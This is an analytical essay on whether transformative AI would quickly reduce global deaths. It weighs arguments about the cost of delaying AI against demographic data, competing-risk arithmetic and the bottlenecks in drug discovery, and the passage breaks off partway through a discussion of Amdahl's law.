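# Whether transformative AI would rapidly reduce global mortality

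## The claim that delaying AI costs tens of millions of lives a year

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence able to do most of the research and economic work that people now do. Some researchers and campaigners want to pause or slow its development because they fear that it could escape human control or kill everyone. One reply is that delay would itself cause deaths, because people die every day of conditions that better science could cure, and transformative AI would do that science very fast. The simplest version of this argument counts everybody who dies in a year, roughly 60 million people, as deaths caused by a year's delay. Apart from the moral question of how to weigh those people against future generations, there is an empirical question of whether the toll is anywhere near that size. The answer depends at least as much on medicine as on AI.

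The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the claim its strongest form in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the small daily risk accumulates and the patient dies fairly soon anyway. Without superintelligence, by which Bostrom means AI far beyond human ability, "170,000 people die every day of disease, aging, and other tragedies". With it, humanity faces new and possibly fatal risks, but may also get cures for all diseases and rejuvenation, meaning treatment that returns an old body to a younger state. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building such systems in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom responds that everyone also dies if nobody builds them.

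The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an October 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He called deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have averted them but was prevented from existing.

### Where the number comes from

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. In *The costs of caution* (2023), an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the journalist Kelsey Piper used a figure of about 150,000 a day, or 55 million a year.

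Published estimates of global deaths support Bostrom's number. Statistics Times (2025), using the United Nations' 2024 population projections, gives 62.4 million deaths for 2024 and 63.1 million, or about 173,000 a day, for 2025. Global Issues' *Inequalities in Human Mortality* (2026) puts the 2026 total at about 64 million. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 61 million for 2023, or 167,000 a day. For the same year, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives 60.1 million, with an uncertainty range of 59.0 to 61.1 million. Piper's figure is about 13% below the United Nations' figure for 2025.

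Estimates of annual deaths can be expected to differ somewhat because many countries keep poor records. According to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), governments reported a cause for only about 21 million of the 61 million deaths in 2023, and statisticians have to model much of the missing data. A difference of a few million deaths has little effect on the argument. The trend matters more over a long delay. The UN projects that annual deaths will rise to about 123 million in 2100, largely because the world will have many more old people.

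### Hazards, life expectancy and life-years

A mortality hazard is the chance per year that a person dies. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million deaths in 2025 in a population of around 8.2 billion, so the average hazard is about 0.77% a year, or one person in 130. Demographers usually write this as 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people and call it the crude death rate. It is crude because it ignores age. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) points out that if two countries have similar mortality at every age, the one with the older population will still have the higher rate. An individual's hazard may be far from the average. Bostrom puts it at 0.05 to 0.08% a year for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, around a tenth of the world figure, and it climbs steeply in old age.

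Life expectancy is the average number of years people of a given age would have left if death rates at every age stayed as they are now. Global Issues' *How Am I Going To Die?* (2026) puts it at 74 years at birth worldwide, up from 46 in 1950, and at 18 more years for people who reach 65, up from 11.

If the annual risk of death never changed with age, life expectancy would be one divided by that risk. Bostrom uses this to estimate how much rejuvenation could extend life. If everyone permanently had a young adult's risk of about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

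A count of lives doesn't show these differences. Medicine can postpone a death by a month or by centuries, so researchers also count life-years, each of which is one year lived by one person. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* calculates years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by a standard life expectancy at that age. With the world averages above, a death at birth is a loss of 74 life-years and a death at 65 is a loss of 18.

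The choice between counting lives saved and counting years of life gained will matter more as populations age. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or older by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995. Curing one disease in a frail 85-year-old and making that person biologically 20 would each count as one life saved, but the first may add little time and the second would, by Bostrom's calculation, add more than 1,000 years.

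### What people use the number for

Bostrom uses it to argue that building superintelligence reasonably soon would lengthen the lives of people who already exist. The paper takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which considers only those people and leaves out anyone who might be born later. Its simplest model offers two options, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, a rounded difference between world life expectancy and the median age. With it, the survivors have 1,400. If launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy whenever

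(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom does not conclude that developers should rush straight to deployment. Fuller versions of the model, which let safety research reduce the risk while people go on dying, often favour getting to very capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it to full use.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) draws a stronger conclusion, in favour of acceleration. Barnett responds to the view that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs any benefit of speed. AIs that destroyed humanity, Barnett argues, would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Extinction by AI would then be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, who also stand to gain from faster medicine. Barnett adds that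 an AI with the technology to kill everyone would also have the technology to cure them.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by only one point, because over that decade "nearly a billion people will die" whom AI-driven medicine might have saved.

The figure of a billion is too high. At the 2025 rate, about 630 million people would die in ten years from all causes, including car crashes and murders. A billion deaths in a decade would require 100 million a year, a level that the UN projections reach only later in the century. But Barnett's two judgements still hold with the lower figure. If every life counts the same, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 82 million deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive, and ten points to 820 million. With 63 million deaths for each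 year of waiting, the one-year delay is well worth it and the ten-year delay is not. The break-even point is a risk reduction of about 0.77 percentage points per year of delay, which equals the average mortality hazard.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the medical premise. If a year's delay led to 6 million deaths rather than 63 million, lowering the risk from AI by less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to offset them.

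Piper accepts that waiting does harm but still wants AI developers to slow down. The essay responds to a critic of the proposed moratorium on AI who had asked people to think of the terminally ill. Piper takes the objection seriously, arguing that nearly all deaths are preventable in principle with good enough medical technology, and that AI could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions of superhuman biomedical researchers, compared with today's tens of thousands of top human ones. On this view, someone who had expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such AI. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI might have been their best hope of living more than a few years longer. Piper still favors slowing down because AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and hopes that more time would help people learn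 to build these systems safely.

Piper and Barnett both assume that medicine would advance very quickly once capable AI arrived, so they differ mainly over the risk of extinction and how much delay would reduce it. Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly lower the risk.

### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast of that advance, which Bostrom cites, comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the pace human researchers would have kept.

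Amodei's timeline starts when what he calls "powerful AI" arrives. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and direct laboratory equipment and human staff. Millions of copies would run, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. This comfortably meets the definition of transformative AI, at least for research. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely to arrive if AI kept improving with computing power for another year or two.

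The factor of ten is a guess with some reasoning behind it. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few gifted people make these discoveries, often years after they became possible, so a lot more talent ought to produce them much faster. Amodei is very sceptical of getting a century's progress in one year because experiments would still take time.

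Amodei expects AI to make it possible to prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says that his list follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. His predictions are also more modest than Bostrom's, because people who live to 150 still age and die, and the gains would come over a period of years after the AI arrives.

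Amodei still supports some restraints on AI despite the forecast. In the 2026 essay, he proposes mandatory safety testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones. In medicine, he worries that drug regulators' procedures could delay a large number of new treatments.

### What would have to be true

A year's delay would cause the full 60 million or so deaths only if AI does not cause a catastrophe of its own and four other conditions hold.

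1. Transformative AI can prevent nearly all deaths. Curing the major diseases one at a time may not be enough for this, and Bostrom's scenario relies on reversing ageing as well. Even then some deaths remain. A hazard of 0.07% a year among 8.2 billion people means nearly 6 million deaths annually, mostly from accidents and other external causes, so complete success would avert about 57 million of the present 63 million.

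2. It does so soon, and for people everywhere. A treatment that reaches the world fifty years after AI arrives comes too late for many of the people in whose name the argument is made. Bostrom's basic model has the hazard drop as soon as superintelligence is launched, which the paper treats as a simplification. For AI slightly short of that level, Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then more time to spread around the world.

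3. Medicine without transformative AI makes slow progress. Deaths that ordinary research would have prevented by then do not belong in the toll. Piper's example has cancer surviving until 2200 without AI, and Bostrom's simpler models keep the hazard constant until launch.

4. A year's delay in AI delays medicine by a full year. The fraction of the delay that carries over is the pass-through, and the full number needs it to be 1. It could be lower if trials or factories set the pace, or if a pause applied only to the most general systems and left specialised medical AI alone. Fortune's writer asked, in reply to Andreessen, whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. Barnett doubts that the two can be separated. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, which also needed an industry able to liquefy helium on a large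 scale, and Barnett expects general-purpose AI to be what builds such industries.

The sections below follow this chain from the causes of death through discovery, clinical trials, regulation, ageing and worldwide delivery, and then calculate how many more people would die if AI were delayed by a year.

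## What people die of and what curing a disease does to mortality

Diseases that mostly affect older people cause about three quarters of the world's deaths. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* divides the 60.0 million deaths of 2023 into three broad groups. The largest is noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia, which usually develop over years and don't spread from person to person.

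| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Share of deaths | Life-years lost | Share of life-years | Life-years lost per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncommunicable diseases | 44.8 million | 75% | 1,035 million | 57% | 23 |
| Infections, pregnancy and birth, malnutrition | 10.3 million | 17% | 553 million | 31% | 54 |
| Injuries, including suicide and violence | 4.9 million | 8% | 221 million | 12% | 45 |
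| All causes | 60.0 million | 100% | 1,809 million | 100% | 30 |

The number of life-years lost is high because the study measures each death against the life expectancy implied by the lowest death rates found in any country. A newborn who dies is counted as losing about 90 years, rather than the 74 years of current world life expectancy.

A growing share of deaths is caused by the diseases of old age. Between 2000 and 2023, deaths from infections, malnutrition and complications of birth fell by 31%, while deaths from noncommunicable diseases rose by 44%.

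The most common cause of death is ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart. WHO estimates that it caused 9.5 million deaths in 2023, followed by stroke at 6.8 million and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, at 3.6 million. Lower respiratory infections such as pneumonia come fourth at 2.7 million, followed by dementia (2.1 million), diabetes (2.0 million) and lung cancer (1.8 million). Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, which groups related diseases together, attributes 32% of deaths to diseases of the heart and circulation and 18% to cancers, so the two groups account for half of all deaths.

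These cause-of-death figures are approximate. Statisticians assign each death a single underlying cause, although many old people die with several diseases at once. Some estimates also have wide margins of error. The estimate of 670,000 malaria deaths, for example, has an uncertainty range of about 260,000 to 1.26 million.

The three groups also don't sort deaths neatly by age. COVID-19 is an infection, but each death from it in 2023 meant a loss of about 24 life-years, similar to a death from a noncommunicable disease, presumably because most of the people it killed were old. Heart defects present from birth count as noncommunicable, but they kill around 100,000 young children a year.

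### Age and income

The average age at death worldwide rose from 46.8 in 1990 to 63.4 in 2023, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. It was 80.9 for women and 74.8 for men in the high-income region, compared with 38.0 and 35.6 in sub-Saharan Africa. Part of that gap reflects sub-Saharan Africa's young population, but children there also face much higher death rates.

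According to Our World in Data, about five million children under five died in 2019. Infections such as pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria killed 2.2 million of them, and problems around birth, such as prematurity and suffocation, killed 1.9 million. Existing medicine could have saved a large share of these children.

WHO also ranks causes of death by national income. In low-income countries, seven of the ten leading causes are infections or conditions of pregnancy, birth and nutrition. Lower respiratory infections are the leading cause there and have killed more than 350,000 people every year since 2000, with no clear decline. In lower-middle-income countries, the top three causes are now ischaemic heart disease, stroke and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each kills roughly twice as many people as in 2000. Eight of the ten leading causes are noncommunicable in upper-middle-income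 countries, as are nine of the ten in high-income countries. New treatments for heart disease, cancer and dementia would therefore help low-income countries, where people die youngest, less than richer ones.

### Competing risks

A person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease. Demographers call causes of death competing risks because they all threaten the same person, who dies of whichever occurs first.

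*What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?* (Keyfitz, 1977) sets out two answers to its title question. The first is that a cure should reduce deaths by 18%, since cancer then killed about 350,000 Americans a year, nearly 18% of all who died. The second is that there would eventually be as many deaths as before, because everyone dies of something and people spared from cancer would die of other causes, such as heart disease. Keyfitz named this puzzle the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

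Each answer is roughly right for a different period. At first, nearly everyone the cure saves stays alive. Keyfitz calculates that if it prevented 30,000 cancer deaths in one month, other causes would kill only about 24 of those people before the month ended. Over the following decades, the survivors reach the ages at which heart disease and other conditions are common. They gain the time between the death they escaped and their eventual death.

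Tuberculosis and childbirth used to kill people who had decades ahead of them, so eliminating those deaths lengthened life considerably. The main causes of death in rich countries now kill people at ages much closer together. Americans who died of cancer were only about ten years younger, on average, than those who died of heart disease.

Medicine therefore gets diminishing returns from each further cure. Keyfitz measures them with a quantity called *H*, the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates fall by 1% at every age:

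*H* = −∫ *l*(*a*) ln *l*(*a*) d*a* ÷ ∫ *l*(*a*) d*a*,

where *l*(*a*) is the proportion of people still alive at age *a*. If the hazard were the same at every age, *H* would be 1, and cutting death rates by 1% would add 1% to life expectancy. If everyone lived to exactly 75 and then died, *H* would be 0. For American men it was 0.33 at the death rates of 1930 and 0.21 at those of 1964. The same proportional improvement in health had come to add over a third less, relative to life expectancy.

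When death rates fall, older people gain more in proportion to the time they have left. For American men aged 60 in 1964, a 1% fall in all death rates would have added 0.69% to their remaining life expectancy. About half of that gain would have come from fewer deaths from heart, circulatory and kidney disease.

### How much life a cure adds

Diminishing returns set in because the risk of death climbs so steeply with age. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that the adult mortality hazard grows roughly exponentially. In modern populations it doubles about every eight years, which corresponds to a growth rate of about 0.087 a year:

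μ(*x*) = *A*e^(0.087*x*),

where μ(*x*) is the hazard at age *x* and *A* sets the general level. On this pattern an 80-year-old is almost 80 times as likely to die within a year as a 30-year-old.

Death rates rise faster with age for some causes than for others. According to Our World in Data, people aged 60 to 64 in France in 1999 died of respiratory disease at almost 440 times the rate of people aged 20 to 24, which is equivalent to the rate doubling about every four and a half years of age. Deaths from accidents, violence and suicide rise more slowly with age, although deadly falls are much more common among old people.

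The Gompertz pattern gives a quick estimate of what a cure is worth. Suppose that it removes a share *s* of the hazard at every adult age. The new hazard, (1 − *s*)*A*e^(0.087*x*), is the same as the old hazard of someone younger by

*g* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) ÷ 0.087 years.

A 70-year-old now has the risk of death that people *g* years younger used to have. Since the shift is the same at every adult age, a young adult's life expectancy rises by about *g* years. Halving the hazard gives everyone the risk that people eight years younger used to have, because the hazard doubles with every eight years of age.

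| Share of adult hazard removed | Years of life added |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 8.0 |
| 75% | 15.9 |
| 90% | 26.5 |
| 99% | 52.9 |

If diseases of the heart and circulation and all cancers account for half the death rate at each adult age, curing them all would add about eight years to life expectancy. Cutting cancer deaths by 95%, as Amodei forecasts AI will help do, would lower the death rate by about 17% and add a little over two years. He also expects people to live to about 150. To raise average life expectancy from 74 to 150 in this way, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every adult age by more than 99.8%.

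### Published estimates

Demographers have a more careful method, the cause-elimination life table. They set the death rate from one cause to zero at every age, leave all other rates unchanged, and recalculate life expectancy. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, which applies the method to ten Latin American countries, describes the results as "a counterfactual exercise and not an epidemiological forecast".

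Keyfitz calculates that eliminating cancer would add 2.265 years to the life expectancy of American men at 1964 death rates. The Gompertz formula gives 2.3 years if cancer causes 18% of deaths. The match is partly luck, since the 18% is for both sexes and a later year.

The official American tables, *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), show that eliminating heart disease would add almost four years to life expectancy. Americans at the time had a 31% chance of eventually dying of it, and with that share the formula gives 4.3 years. The formula probably overestimates the gain because heart disease causes a larger share of deaths in extreme old age, when people have few years left to gain, than in middle age.

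Eliminating heart disease, which caused nearly a third of American deaths, would have lengthened the average life by about 5%. The people who would have died of it would have gained an average of 12 or 13 years each. The figure in the table of world causes is much higher, at 23 life-years per death, because it includes poor countries, where people die of these diseases younger, and because it assumes that everyone who died could otherwise have expected to live as long as people in the healthiest countries.

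### Where the estimate fails

The Gompertz formula is no use for children. The hazard is high at birth, falls to a minimum in childhood, and starts its long climb only in adulthood. The blogger dynomight, in *Life with hazard ratios*, gives an approximation that works for any age:

gain in life expectancy ≈ Σ *s*(*t*) × *P*(*t*) × *L*(*t*).

Here *s*(*t*) is the share of the hazard removed at age *t*, *P*(*t*) is the probability of dying at that age, and *L*(*t*) is the average number of years people of that age have left. Suppose 4% of newborns die in infancy and would otherwise have lived to 70. Saving all of them adds 0.04 × 70, or 2.8 years, to life expectancy at birth. That is more than American men would have gained from a cure for cancer in 1964.

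The same imbalance appears worldwide. Disorders of newborns caused 1.6 million deaths in 2023, under 3% of the total. But they accounted for 8% of all life-years lost, more than any other single cause.

The formula becomes unreliable when medicine removes most of the hazard. Noncommunicable diseases cause 75% of deaths worldwide, so curing all of them would still remove less than 90% of the hazard, leaving deaths from infections and injuries. People would live longer than the formula predicts if those remaining risks rose only slowly with age, but pneumonia and falls kill far more old people than young ones and would continue to do so as long as bodies aged.

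Cause-elimination tables and the formula also assume that causes of death are independent, meaning that someone saved from one disease is otherwise as healthy as anyone else of the same age. Keyfitz thinks this is usually too optimistic. People who get cancer tend to be more prone to other illnesses, so Keyfitz treats the calculated gains as upper limits.

The estimate can also be too low. *Competing risks to breast cancer mortality in Catalonia* points out that smoking, body weight and diet affect both breast cancer and heart disease. If fewer women died of breast cancer because fewer smoked, deaths from heart disease would fall as well, and the estimate does not include that benefit.

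A drug that saves cancer patients late in their illness is therefore likely to add less life than the tables suggest, while a treatment that acts on something several diseases share could add more. Keyfitz considered whether cancer and heart disease are merely different results of cells ageing. In that case, "the proper entity to attack is the process of aging itself".

### Why annual deaths fall and then climb back

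Imagine a world in which 60 million people are born every year and 60 million die, all of them as adults whose risks follow the Gompertz pattern. One day a treatment reaches everyone and permanently removes a quarter of the hazard. In the first year 45 million people die instead of 60 million. But 60 million are still born each year, and all of them die eventually, so annual deaths have to return to 60 million. If a treatment removes a share *s* of the hazard, annual deaths *t* years later are

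60 million × (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*e^(−0.087*t*)).

| Share of hazard removed | Deaths a year at first | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 50 years | Extra people alive in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45 million | 53 million | 57 million | 59 million | 60 million | 0.2 billion |
| 50% | 30 million | 42 million | 51 million | 56 million | 59 million | 0.5 billion |
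| 90% | 6 million | 13 million | 23 million | 36 million | 54 million | 1.6 billion |

Half of the initial reduction in deaths disappears within ten years if the treatment removes a quarter of the hazard, and in about 28 years if it removes 90%. The real population is also growing and ageing, so annual deaths would rise anyway, and the return of postponed deaths would add to that rise.

Keyfitz's figures for cancer show the same pattern. A cure would initially lower the American death rate by nearly 18%, but in a population of steady size the eventual reduction would be only about 3%, because the number of deaths a year would return to its original level in a slightly larger population.

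This makes a count of deaths a poor measure of what a treatment achieves. In the example with a quarter of the hazard removed, annual deaths are 15 million lower than they would have been in the first year, 7 million lower after ten years and almost no lower after fifty. Yet each person still lives 3.3 years longer because of the treatment. With 60 million births a year, almost 200 million more people are alive than would otherwise be, which adds almost 200 million life-years every year for as long as the treatment remains in use.

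Strictly speaking, medicine only postpones deaths. A vaccine said to prevent a child's death postpones it by most of a lifetime. Life-years measure how long deaths are postponed but leave out other benefits. A cure for cancer, for example, would also spare patients a great deal of suffering and free hospital beds and staff for other people.

The number of deaths can be a misleading measure of mortality. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* reports that deaths rose by 18% between 2000 and 2023, from 50.7 million to 60.0 million. Over the same period, the age-standardised death rate, which adjusts for population ageing, fell by 30%. The number of life-years lost fell by 12% because people were dying at older ages.

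WHO reports that in high-income countries, annual deaths from ischaemic heart disease fell by 18% over those years and deaths from stroke fell by 26%. Deaths from dementia nearly quadrupled, moving it from the seventh to the third leading cause of death. WHO attributes the rise in deaths from most leading diseases in these countries mainly to population ageing. Some people who survived to 70 because of better heart care will have gone on to reach ages when dementia is common.

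## How much AI can speed up biomedical discovery

Curing one disease adds only a few years to the average life, so a large fall in mortality would take many new treatments, or a few that act on something many diseases share. Drug companies already use AI mainly for discovering treatments, the stage before testing on patients, and forecasts of very fast medical progress assume that far more capable AI would transform this stage.

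### The steps before human testing

Drug discovery usually begins with a target, which is a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists design a compound that acts on the target, make variants of it, and test them in cells and then in animals. The best variant becomes the preclinical candidate. If it passes further safety tests, the company asks regulators for permission to try it in people.

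Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, puts the usual time to reach a preclinical candidate at 2.5 to 4 years and the average for its own programmes at 12 to 18 months. Its chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules in each programme. The company has a product to sell, but the way it saves time is plausible, because chemists with better predictions make fewer compounds that turn out to be useless.

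Each step has different bottlenecks. The timings in this table come from McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* and Malina's *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, two essays on why biology experiments are slow.

| Step | What mainly limits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Thinking, and data on what goes wrong in patients | Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, so researchers can rarely follow one case from start to finish |
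| Designing a molecule | Thinking and computation, if chemists know the target's shape | Insilico makes 60 to 200 molecules per programme |
| Testing in cells | Laboratory work and the growth of cells | Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week; human cells divide about once a day |
| Testing in animals | The pace of living things | One round of experiments in mice takes two to four weeks |

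Researchers can also find a drug without knowing its target or understanding the disease. On the podcast *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Trefethen describe how the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou discovered the malaria drug artemisinin. She went through more than 2,000 traditional recipes, picked out a few hundred, and tested dozens of them in the laboratory, in animals and in people. A language model could read the recipes quickly, but somebody would still have to test them.

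### The case for a large speed-up

Amodei bases his forecast of a tenfold speed-up on the marginal returns to intelligence, his term for how much extra progress comes from extra intelligence when laboratories, data and everything else stay the same. He thinks these returns are high in biology, and gives CRISPR as an example of a discovery that could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

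A schizophrenia drug that US regulators approved in 2024 has a similar history. In the 1990s, researchers tested a compound called xanomeline on people with Alzheimer's disease. It did little for their memory but reduced their hallucinations and delusions. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, because the receptors it acts on are in the gut as well as the brain, and its developers stopped working on it. Much later, other researchers combined it with a second drug, trospium, which blocks its effects outside the brain. Trefethen says that whenever somebody finds a new use for an old drug, he wonders why nobody thought of it earlier. He expects AI to be good at finding such uses, provided it has access to the relevant medical records.

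Piper argues that hundreds of millions of AI researchers would make the top research workforce about 10,000 times as large as it is now. Trefethen describes an optimistic view, common among his friends in San Francisco, that these researchers would work out the smallest set of experiments needed to understand the human body. People would run the experiments within a few years, and patients would then each get a personal regimen of pills to keep them well.

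Making a research workforce 10,000 times as large may speed up progress by less than a factor of 10,000. Suppose that the speed of progress is proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much each addition helps. Amodei's tenfold speed-up then corresponds to a λ of 0.25, because 10,000^0.25 = 10. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 19% faster, so his forecast, applied to Piper's workforce, already implies steeply diminishing returns. But the speed-up is very sensitive to λ. It would be about 2.5-fold if λ were 0.1 and 100-fold if λ were 0.5. Nobody has increased a research workforce 10,000-fold, so there is no good way to measure λ over that range.

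### More research, fewer drugs per dollar

The pharmaceutical industry's record suggests that λ may be low. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) because it is the opposite of Moore's law, the observation that computer chips get exponentially cheaper and better. One explanation they gave is that a new drug has to improve on all the good, cheap ones that already exist. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, but the cost remains very high. According to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026), developing a new drug can cost up to $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years.

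Much of that money goes to clinical trials, so Eroom's law is not a pure measure of how hard discovery has become. Still, costs rose while the tools of discovery improved enormously. According to McCarty, the price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. An essay by the company Markov Bio describes similar progress in studying single cells. In 2017, one experiment could profile 50,000 worm cells, and by 2020 another could profile four million human cells. The essay concludes that medicine has not accelerated to match.

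Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which opposes the race to build superintelligence, thinks AI companies have misunderstood what holds cancer research back. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) questions whether it is a shortage of intelligence. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she argues that medical knowledge has already grown rapidly without much benefit to patients. By some estimates, it took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days. Universities have trained more scientists than laboratories have room for. Yet she says the number of new treatments approved has stayed "markedly flat". When she looked up the survival rate for the cancer that killed her father more than ten years ago, it had hardly changed.

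Some of this evidence is weak. A doubling time of 73 days can only reflect the quantity of information, most of which is not insight. In a 2022 essay, Markov Bio disputes that approvals are flat. It says US regulators were approving more new kinds of drug than ever, but agrees that patients have gained far less than the growth of research would suggest.

The surplus of scientists is a better argument. If trained people already can't get a laboratory bench, millions of AI researchers would have to wait for one too. They would help only if their ideas were much better than those already waiting to be tested, or if they could somehow provide more benches. Amodei would presumably reply that their ideas would be better. He thinks a few exceptional people make most of the big discoveries. If he is right, the effect of adding thousands of ordinary scientists is weak evidence of what adding thousands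 of exceptional ones would do.

Markov Bio explains the disappointing results differently, in a way that is more favourable to AI. Biologists try to reduce living systems to mechanisms that a person can understand, and Markov Bio argues that this approach can't make use of the large amount of new data. A machine-learning system could learn to predict and control cells without such an explanation. Even so, Markov Bio expects the main limit over the next few decades to be the capacity to run experiments on good physical stand-ins for the human body.

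### Why AlphaFold worked

The most impressive example of AI replacing laboratory work is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated structure, which determines what it can bind to. Imaging even a handful of proteins could take a doctoral student much of their twenties, according to an article in Transformer, a publication about AI. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted structures for all human proteins at once. A structural biologist who is friends with the article's writer thought that everything he had been working on was finished.

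AlphaFold learned to predict these structures from existing examples rather than deriving them from the laws of physics. The examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists had been depositing structures they worked out by experiment. Cancer Research UK (2026) traces the archive to its founding at Brookhaven in 1971 and argues that AlphaFold could not have existed without it. The problem was also unusually well defined. The input was a sequence of amino acids, the output was a three-dimensional shape, and scientists already had ways to check whether the shape was right.

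AlphaFold's predicted protein structures have been useful for drug discovery. The Cancer Research UK article reports that they doubled the number of proteins that the author's laboratory considers druggable, meaning that a drug could plausibly act on them. But knowing a protein's shape is not enough to establish its role in a disease. Even a complete set of perfect structures would not explain why some tumours spread to other organs.

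Researchers have also declared this kind of problem solved before. Dattani quotes a blog post by the biologist Claus Wilke, who remembers reading papers in the early 2000s that gave the impression that protein docking was solved by 2003 and enzyme design by 2008. Both are still active areas of research twenty years later. Wilke thinks people have applied AI mostly to problems that had plenty of data and were likely to succeed, so the successes aren't representative of biology in general.

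### Data that do not exist yet

Cancer has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. "Cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, and the cells within each tumour carry different mutations and keep evolving during treatment. A biopsy shows a small sample of those cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so nobody can watch the same cell change. Researchers can watch cells evolve in a dish, but a dish lacks the immune system, blood supply and other organs that affect a real tumour.

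Basic biology has gaps of the same kind. McCarty points out that *E. coli*, the most thoroughly studied microbe, still has hundreds of genes whose function is unknown. When scientists deleted *Akt1*, a gene important for growth, in mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the other 60% seemed completely normal. No theory would have predicted those percentages. Javorsky contrasts this with mathematics and physics, where an AI can reason from known rules. In biology, she says, there are "no first principles to work with", and simulating even a minute of a human body from the underlying physics is far beyond any possible computer.

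That is probably too strong as a general claim, because AlphaFold found useful regularities without first principles, but it found them in a very large set of measurements. The other medical successes that Javorsky lists also relied on large datasets. AI is good at finding breast cancer because radiologists have labelled huge numbers of mammograms, and good at predicting whether a compound will be toxic because drug companies have long records of which compounds were toxic.

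AI could also search large amounts of old data. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, whom Transformer quotes, questions how much of it anyone can clean up and organize. The article describes surgical measurements that its writer recorded in an ordinary notebook as a graduate student less than ten years ago. AI can't recover an important variable that scientists never wrote down, however intelligent it is, but it might well find things that people have missed in the better records.

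Many companies now run experiments mainly to produce training data for AI. They can do this quickly for cells and molecules, but it is much harder for the outcomes that matter most to patients. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gives the example of a treatment meant to lengthen a primate's life. Each measurement takes a primate's lifetime, and researchers are "not going to be able to scale" it in any practical way. The same problem affects any slow disease, including most of the common causes of death in old age.

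Trey Ideker, who leads a US government-backed cancer programme, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make "a massive dent in cancer" within eight years but that AI alone would not solve it.

### Experiments that have to wait for one another

Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If a round of mouse experiments takes two to four weeks, a team can run 13 to 26 rounds in a year. A project that needs 30 rounds in succession will take between 14 months and a little over two years, however many researchers are planning it.

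Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much such fixed steps matter. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

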